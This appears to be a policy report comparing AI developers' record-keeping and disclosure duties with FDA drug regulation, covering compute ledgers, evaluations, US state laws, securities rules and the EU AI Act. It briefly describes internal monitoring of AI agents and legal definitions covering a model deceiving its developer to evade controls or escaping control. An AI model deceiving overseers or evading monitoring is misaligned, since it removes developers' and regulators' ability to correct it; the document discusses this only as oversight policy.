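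The curve also doesn't show why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026. AI may be speeding up the company's research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Dated training plans and logs could settle much of this argument, because they would show when researchers found each improvement.

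Loss figures are moderately sensitive. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

### Where the computing power goes

Compute records list which chips ran which job, for how long and for whom. They show what a company is working on, whatever it emphasises in public. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

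In September 2026 Anthropic published figures for one week in July, when safety research used 6% of its AI research and development compute, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure the whole safety effort. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety research. Outsiders could check it if Anthropic published its definitions and let them reclassify a random sample of computing jobs.

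*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much fuller record, a ledger with an entry for every job the company runs. For a research job, the entry would name the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data, and link to any jobs that job started. When someone used a model, the ledger would record the account, the model and the amount of text. It would also keep a transcript, unless the company had promised the customer not to store one.

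The company would then measure the computing power of all its chips in a common unit and sort the jobs run on them by purpose. In an invented example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 4% to systems that monitor for misuse, while 7% sits idle. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

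Dean and Larsen want the ledger so that auditors can verify a deliberate slowdown in AI development. A regulator that isn't planning a slowdown could still use it to find unreported training runs. Sorting jobs into safety and capability work would be difficult, because one project can improve both. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that auditors would have to look for chips missing from the ledger, because a company could use them to run anything it wanted to hide.

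Even a perfect ledger of chip use wouldn't show how efficiently a company used its chips, and many strong models now fall below the legal compute threshold. The full entries are highly sensitive because they connect code, staff and customers, while totals reveal far less.

### Tests, red-team reports and release decisions

Evaluation results are the most direct evidence of whether a model can do something dangerous, but scores are easy to misread. A full transcript records what the testers asked and what the model wrote and did, so a reader can see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because the testing software broke. Only a lack of skill is reassuring, since an attacker may find a way around a refusal.

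Some tests resemble drug trials. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes an exercise in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. To judge the result, a regulator would need the same details as for a drug trial, such as how many novices took part and how many gave up.

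Test transcripts can't show what the model would do with better tools or prompts, or how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Transcripts of biology or hacking tests may contain dangerous instructions. Publishing the questions can also make a test unreliable, because later models may learn the answers in training.

Red-team reports describe how testers tried to get past the model's safeguards and what happened. They can prove that a particular attack works, but not that the model resists every attack. Attackers could use a report to exploit any weakness it describes that the company hasn't yet fixed.

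Release records show what the company knew about a model and why it released it. Some developers publish safety frameworks that explain in advance how test results will affect their decisions, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The decision memo and any written objections would show whether the developer followed its framework and whether the people in charge had seen the worst results, which Boeing's chief project engineer had not. But the tobacco files suggest that staff may keep their doubts out of such a memo. These records are more likely to embarrass a company than to help its competitors, although they may reveal future products.

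### Incidents and internal use

An incident log records what went wrong when people used the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined FDA-style oversight of AI in *Safe before sale* (2023) and recommended that companies also disclose near misses. Logs include only the failures that someone noticed. They can be sensitive because they may contain customers' conversations or describe weaknesses that the company hasn't fixed.

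Anthropic's figures on AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, show how hard it is to know what is missing from a log. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of the company's internal platforms. Anthropic reported that monitors covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50.

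Such a low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors rarely catch them. Outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known examples of misbehaviour to tell which. PyTorchKR lists that rate among the things Anthropic would have to publish.

Records of internal use can also show how much of the work AI already does in building new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public tests of a model's abilities can't reveal this, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Anthropic introduced an index to measure this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

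To build its index of AI's part in research and development, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its model Claude analyzed how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in each on a six-level scale. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely without people.

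Outsiders would want another company's model to check these ratings, since Claude was grading its own contribution. The index also doesn't show how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic has estimated that the productivity gain from AI would have to be about ten times larger to double its overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers this estimate far too high and guesses that making staff work about five times faster would be enough. Companies treat such evidence as very sensitive, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluation group METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

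### An AI dossier beside a drug application

The table sets an illustrative AI dossier beside the records that the FDA receives about a drug.

| Drug records | AI dossier | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan and trial protocols | Training plan and test plan, dated before the run | AI has no agreed main outcome |
| Ingredients and manufacturing method | Data sources, code and training logs | Repeating a training run to check it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars |
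| Production records for certain batches | Ledger of computing jobs | A ledger would also cover research on other models |
| Samples of the drug | Saved versions of the model | Anyone who steals a saved version can copy the product perfectly |
| Animal studies | Tests of smaller or earlier versions | Abilities can jump unpredictably in the full model |
| Reports of every trial, including a short account of abandoned ones | Results of every evaluation and red-team exercise, including abandoned ones | The regulator has no earlier filings to check the list against |
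| Data on each patient, and case report forms | Full transcripts of tests | Test conversations may not resemble real use |
| Summary of the evidence | Memo explaining the release decision | The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug |
| Proposed label | System card and list of permitted uses | A general-purpose model has no single intended use |
| Side-effect reports | Incident log, including near misses | Fewer professionals are in a position to notice harm |
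| No equivalent | Records of internal use | A company can use one model to build the next |

An AI company could also file its dossier in stages, as drug companies do, beginning with the training plan and test plan. That would make it harder to drop a test after seeing a bad result.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The FDA can judge whether a drug works against an agreed endpoint, the main outcome named in the trial protocol. The AI Now Institute points out that developers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test this way.

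The problem is less serious for dangers than for benefits. Some developers' safety frameworks already name dangerous abilities in advance, and a regulator could use these as endpoints, but there is no comparable list of benefits. The AI Now Institute wants developers to provide evidence of benefits as well as risks, since a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking if nobody has measured what people gain from it.

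General-purpose models also have no single intended use. The FDA can accept harsh side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. An AI model's ability to find flaws in software helps both people who fix those flaws and people who exploit them, so a single judgment of the model will be wrong for some users.

The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on interviews with 20 experts to compare foundation models with the FDA's highest-risk medical devices. It found the models at least as complex and potentially as dangerous, but warned that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts. It proposes that one regulator examine the general model while existing agencies review particular uses, such as those in medicine. Each agency would have a more specific question to answer, but regulators could still miss harms that build up across many uses.

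A pill keeps the same active ingredient for years, but a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools after release, so a dossier could soon describe a version that nobody uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers document the changes they plan or can foresee. That would help with scheduled updates, but a regulator would also need a log of the changes developers actually made and a rule for which ones require new tests.

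A disclosure rule tied to a model's release would miss internal use before then, whereas the FDA learns about a drug before the first human trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that developers notify regulators before large training runs, which would close much of this gap for models large enough to require notification.

The FDA also relies on doctors, insurers and whistleblowers to notice what its reviewers miss. The AI Now Institute finds few equivalents in AI, where the people affected are often not the users. If an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, the applicants may never learn of it and so can't report a mistake, so an AI incident log will probably be even less complete than the FDA's side-effect reports.

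### Could record-keeping rules create the missing knowledge?

Supporters of disclosure reply that record-keeping rules could produce much of the missing knowledge, as the FDA's rules did for drugs. The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA's history includes many disputes about how to measure a drug's effects, so regulation partly shaped today's endpoints, the outcomes that drug trials measure. If a regulator required AI companies to choose which outcome to measure before each test and report the result, it could develop endpoints for AI over time.

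Anthropic's index partly supports this reply. No existing file showed how much of the company's research Claude was leading, so Anthropic had to build the measure from scattered work records. A regulator could require every leading developer to do the same with a common method, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to demand new evidence as well as existing files. But Anthropic chose what to measure and had an interest in doing it well, whereas a company forced to produce such a measure might do the minimum.

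The AI Now Institute accepts that documentation could make development slower and more expensive and discourage open experimentation. But it also expects documentation to help companies keep track of how they built their systems and to give outside auditors more information. It suggests investing in better tools for tracking changes to AI systems, which would reduce the burden on small companies.

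The reply is strongest for records that a company can easily make at the time but can't reconstruct afterwards. Someone can test a model again years later if the developer has kept the right version, but if nobody wrote down why managers released it despite a bad result, a regulator will have to rely on the managers' memories.

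## What must AI developers disclose in the United States?

Most disclosure duties on American AI developers come from state law. The federal government briefly had a reporting rule that in some ways required more than the state laws that followed.

### The federal rule lasted just over a year

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies for national defence.

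Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Because the reports covered planned runs, the department could learn about a model before its training began. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reports went only to the government, so outsiders can't judge whether it made good use of them. An executive order is also a weak basis for a reporting system because the next president can revoke it alone, while repealing a state law takes a vote of the legislature.

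### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators replaced its original text with one that follows California's law almost word for word in many places.

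Both laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. A well-funded start-up with revenue below that threshold could train one of the world's most capable models and have to provide little more than a short factual report and notice of serious incidents.

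| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of risk assessments | The same, but the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail" |
| What smaller frontier developers publish | A short report of basic facts about each new frontier model | The same |
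| What large developers send the state in confidence | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
| How often they send it | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one happened |
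| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use reports are exempt | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

California's Attorney General enforces the state's penalties, according to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. New York's main penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law without risking those fines. New York also makes large developers pay for running its office.

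New York's act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a "disclosure statement". The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office that receives the statement has no power under the act to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

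Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. Its main addition, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), is an annual audit of developers' safety practices by an independent third party. An auditor could compare a company's public summary with its files, a check that neither California nor New York has arranged. How much the audits achieve will depend on which files the auditors can see.

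*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to disclose development records, since a duty to disclose whatever tests a company ran would not need updating as the technology changed.

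### Developers supply frameworks and summaries

The framework is the longest document the laws require. A large developer must use it to explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal use, among other topics. The developer must follow its own framework. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

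This gives legal force to promises that companies could previously break freely, but the state doesn't decide what they promise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company may find it easier to comply with a vague framework than a strict one.

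The report on a new model is due by the day of release. Every frontier developer must include seven basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information.

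The laws change little for a company that already publishes good system cards, except that it must now keep publishing them. They should affect other companies more, since most companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index did not report risk tests at release.

Neither law requires a company to send the state its test transcripts, training logs, saved models or release memos. Neither requires disclosures about training data, although a separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of it. An FDA reviewer who doubts a statement in a drug company's summary can check the supporting data, but SB 53's reporting rules don't entitle a California official to ask for more than the developer's report.

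Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the closest either law comes to a record-keeping rule, but it covers only the redacted passages. For example, a company that redacts a paragraph about a failed test must keep that paragraph, but the rule doesn't require it to keep the test transcripts.

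Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An attorney general would probably need the company's internal files to prove a violation. A lawsuit or investigation could produce those files, but only if someone already suspected a problem and the files still existed.

Insiders may be the most likely source of such suspicions, as they were at Ranbaxy. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

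### Which dangers count

The risk summaries need to cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

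The definition leaves out most of the harm an AI model might do. If a chatbot worsened the mental health of thousands of teenagers, no single incident would meet the definition. Drug companies, by contrast, must report each serious and unexpected adverse event, even if it affects only one patient. The AI laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already publicly available in much the same form.

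The bar for a critical safety incident is similarly high. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. If someone steals a model's weights, for example, the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The failures that OpenAI found during internal use of its long-task model in July 2026 would count only if they met that description, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they did. DuPont similarly decided what the EPA needed to know about PFOA.

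California will publish anonymized annual totals of reported incidents from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. The totals may well be zero, because the laws cover so few companies and define incidents so narrowly. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that nobody noticed, or that companies interpreted the definition in their own favor.

### How California made internal-use assessments confidential

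SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. That bill would have required large developers to keep the results of their risk assessments, hire independent auditors and give the Attorney General unredacted records on request. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it and commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues.

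In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that SB 53 would now require public disclosures, based on that report's recommendations. In an early analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted developers to disclose when a model exceeded a danger threshold, what they did about it, and whether they could still shut the model down.

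The bill also dealt with models that a company used only internally. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a provision on "internal use assessment publication" in its outline of the August version. On 5 September legislators amended the bill so that companies would send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing the assessments, and exempted the summaries from public-records requests. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

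In the same round of changes and earlier ones, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

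The September amendment replaced public readers with a government office and let the company send a summary of each internal-use assessment. There is a reasonable case for keeping these assessments confidential. They may describe unreleased products or security weaknesses, and a company may write more frankly if its competitors won't read the result. But if the aim was only to protect secrets, the state could have received the full assessments in confidence.

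Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal through which the office collects the summaries. Members of the public can use the same portal to report incidents. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, and the office's annual report has to cover only incidents. The public may therefore never learn whether anyone read the summaries. This matters because, as the committee wrote, the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model.

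### Could New York ask for more?

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives New York's office a power that California's lacks, to adopt rules to carry out the act. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The act gives three examples, in a list that is explicitly not complete: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

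The office could probably require a fuller account of an incident after the first 72-hour report. It might also ask for the complete internal-use assessments or the test results behind a public summary. Such requests would fit the act's stated purpose of giving the government timely and accurate information.

A company could reasonably object that permission to "consider" a requirement does not clearly include permission to impose one, and that all three examples are modest compared with a demand for raw test data. New York courts also limit how much policy an agency can make by itself. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made choices that belonged to the legislature. A rule requiring specific records to check a specific statement would be easier to defend than one requiring every developer to submit a dossier.

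The office could also add questions to the disclosure form under Section 1428. The section requires the disclosure statement to contain all the information the office asks for, then lists names, owners and contacts. A court might hold that any added questions had to resemble the items on that list.

California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. If California wants more records, it will probably need a new law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November, so the state may be moving in that direction. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie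 Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### Many leading models fall below the threshold

Legislators used 10^26 operations as a rough sign that a model might be dangerous. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer. The company clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models are above the threshold and several of its Opus models are below it.

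The effect depends on which duties belong to the company and which to each model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one model above the threshold. Neither law has a rule under which it later loses that status. But almost every duty that follows concerns only its frontier models:

| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | The company's frontier models |
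| Publish a report at release | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Send summaries of internal-use risks | Large frontier developers | Frontier models that the company uses itself |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Incidents involving a frontier model |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Risks from frontier models, because of how the laws define catastrophic risk |
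| File New York's disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | The company as a whole |

Anthropic needs a framework if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold. But it doesn't have to publish a risk summary when it releases a Claude model below the threshold, or report an incident in which that model deceived its developers. California encourages but doesn't require companies to report incidents with smaller models. Anthropic can voluntarily publish a system card for such a model.

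The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes the developer makes to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and spends another 2 × 10^25 on post-training, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If it later uses 2 × 10^25 more to make a new version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. Outsiders can't calculate this total unless they know how the company's models are related.

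The definition of a frontier model doesn't mention compute used for other models. A company could train a huge model for its own use and use it to write training material for a smaller one. The huge model would be a frontier model, and the company would have to give the state confidential summaries about its internal use. But the company could sell the smaller model, which might be nearly as capable, without publishing a report.

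California's legislators partly created this problem when they narrowed SB 53 in 2025. One of their changes excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The committee warned at the time that developers might eventually need less compute to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider, among other things, whether companies could tell in advance that a model is covered and whether outsiders could verify it. Its recommendations have no effect unless the legislature adopts them. New York's office can also suggest changes, but it probably can't fix the problem with a rule, because section 1425 limits the act to frontier models.

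Lowering the threshold would cover more models, and the revenue test would still spare small companies most of the work. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, so any new threshold might soon be out of date. A more durable rule would require a large frontier developer to report on every model that is about as capable as its best one, however much compute it used. However, someone would have to measure capability, which is harder to define than a count of operations.

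### What investors can learn

Securities law also requires disclosure, and it has no compute threshold. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must describe the company's business and risks and include material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Anthropic filed a prospectus in 2026, so these rules now apply to a leading AI developer.

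A company's framework might forbid it to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it has stronger safeguards. If tests show that its next model has those abilities, the delay could cost the company billions of dollars in sales, so investors would want to know about it. SEC staff can question a draft prospectus, and companies often respond by amending it. Readers who compare the versions can sometimes learn what a company first left out.

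Investors can also enforce these rules. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. The RAISE Act, by contrast, gives private citizens no right to sue. Once the company's shares are trading, it must also file annual and quarterly reports and disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material.

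But these rules exist to protect investors, so a company may not have to mention a danger to the public that is unlikely to affect its share price. A prospectus is also a summary written by the company and its lawyers, who have good reason to list every conceivable risk in general terms. Readers can't tell from a warning that "our models could cause harm" whether a model has already failed a safety test. Drug companies' announcements about FDA rejections, which left out most of the agency's reasons, are a discouraging precedent. Developers that stay private avoid most of these duties.

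### Will federal law replace the state laws?

When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he argued that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". Congress could instead block the state laws, a step known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges to block them.

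By June 2026, the press was reporting that the White House might offer technology companies some pre-emption if they supported a package of online safety bills. *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged the companies to refuse.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have put forward a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft, so the state laws are unaffected for now.

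If Congress passed the draft as written, companies would probably argue that it blocked all three state laws. The states could reply that requiring a report at release regulates a model's sale, not its development. That defence would be weakest for the rules on internal use, which are the only ones that give a state regular information about models before release. The federal government's arrangement for early access to models is voluntary.

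A federal duty to report incidents could also change what the states receive, even without pre-emption. Both California and New York can accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's incident-reporting rule. California can accept a federal standard that doesn't require reports to the state, so its Office of Emergency Services could lose its main source of information about incidents. But New York requires developers to send its office a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. In both states, large developers would still have to submit the internal-use summaries.

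## What can regulators in the European Union and China demand?

European officials can demand much more from AI developers than any American state can. They may ask for the files that support a company's summary and, if those don't answer their questions, for access to the model itself. Chinese officials review a company's documents before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

### What the EU requires companies to write down

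The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with these rules.

The main duties are in *Article 53*, whose current text the European Commission publishes online. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. *Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the contents, including the model's size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data and how the company filtered it, and the compute and energy used.

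These are all descriptions, so a company could write an accurate account of its tests and delete the transcripts without breaking this rule. The documentation is more like the written parts of a drug application than like its tables of patient data.

Developers must also give information about their models to companies that build products on them. A firm that turns someone else's model into a hiring tool has its own legal duties, which it can't meet without knowing the model's limits. The required information, listed in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks and how it works with other software. Developers can still protect their trade secrets.

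The public gets a summary of the material used for training, but the summary doesn't have to mention safety tests. Companies use the AI Office's template to list the main data collections and explain other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The summary is meant partly to help copyright holders learn whether a company used their work.

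Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Many of the 2026 Claude models that fell below the American threshold are probably above the European one. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its training used less compute.

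Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The technical documentation must also cover the developer's evaluation methods and results. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

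### The power to ask for more

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a company is complying. That could include test transcripts, training logs or the memo explaining a release, if the company still has them.

If the documents are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets evaluators request the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off software that records what the evaluators do, which stops the company from training its next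 model on their questions.

A company that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Christoph (2026) calculated in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

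The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it finishes investigating, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the Act. But the Commission has to find a reason to intervene, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug until the FDA is satisfied.

The confidentiality rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* protects trade secrets and source code. It also limits officials to data that is "strictly necessary" and makes them delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A company could cite the necessity limit to resist a broad request for raw records. The deletion requirement reduces the damage from a leak, but it could also stop the AI Office from building an archive. FDA reviewers can compare a new drug with decades of earlier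 applications, whereas an AI Office that deleted each file after closing a case would find it harder to notice that several developers had made the same mistake.

### The model report under the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a developer should assess systemic risks. The Commission therefore had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Meta has not, and Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more information requests.

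Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires much more than a typical system card contains. The company must justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, state what would undermine that conclusion, and describe how it decided to go ahead. It must give all evaluation results relevant to systemic risks, explain how testers ran and scored each test, and compare the risks with and without safeguards. It must also attach any available reports by outside evaluators.

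In the report, the company must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of AI to do the work, and how it has used the model to build, supervise or test other models. The AI Office can therefore learn something about internal use, but only of models that the company is releasing.

The Code also requires companies to include, for each relevant evaluation, at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers asked and what the model did. Five examples can reveal a broken test or a badly written question, but they are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a model gave dangerous help in 2% of test runs, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the five examples showed it (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

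The report is due by the day of release, and the company can't redact it unless a national security law requires it to. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risks. The AI Office may therefore receive the detailed test results about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

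A signatory must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the signatory is deliberately changing a model already on sale, it must update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates make the report less likely to describe a version that is no longer in use.

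Incident reports have their own deadlines:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report, counted from when the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

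These categories are much wider than those in the American state laws. Serious harm to one person's mental health counts, for instance. The company must follow up every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

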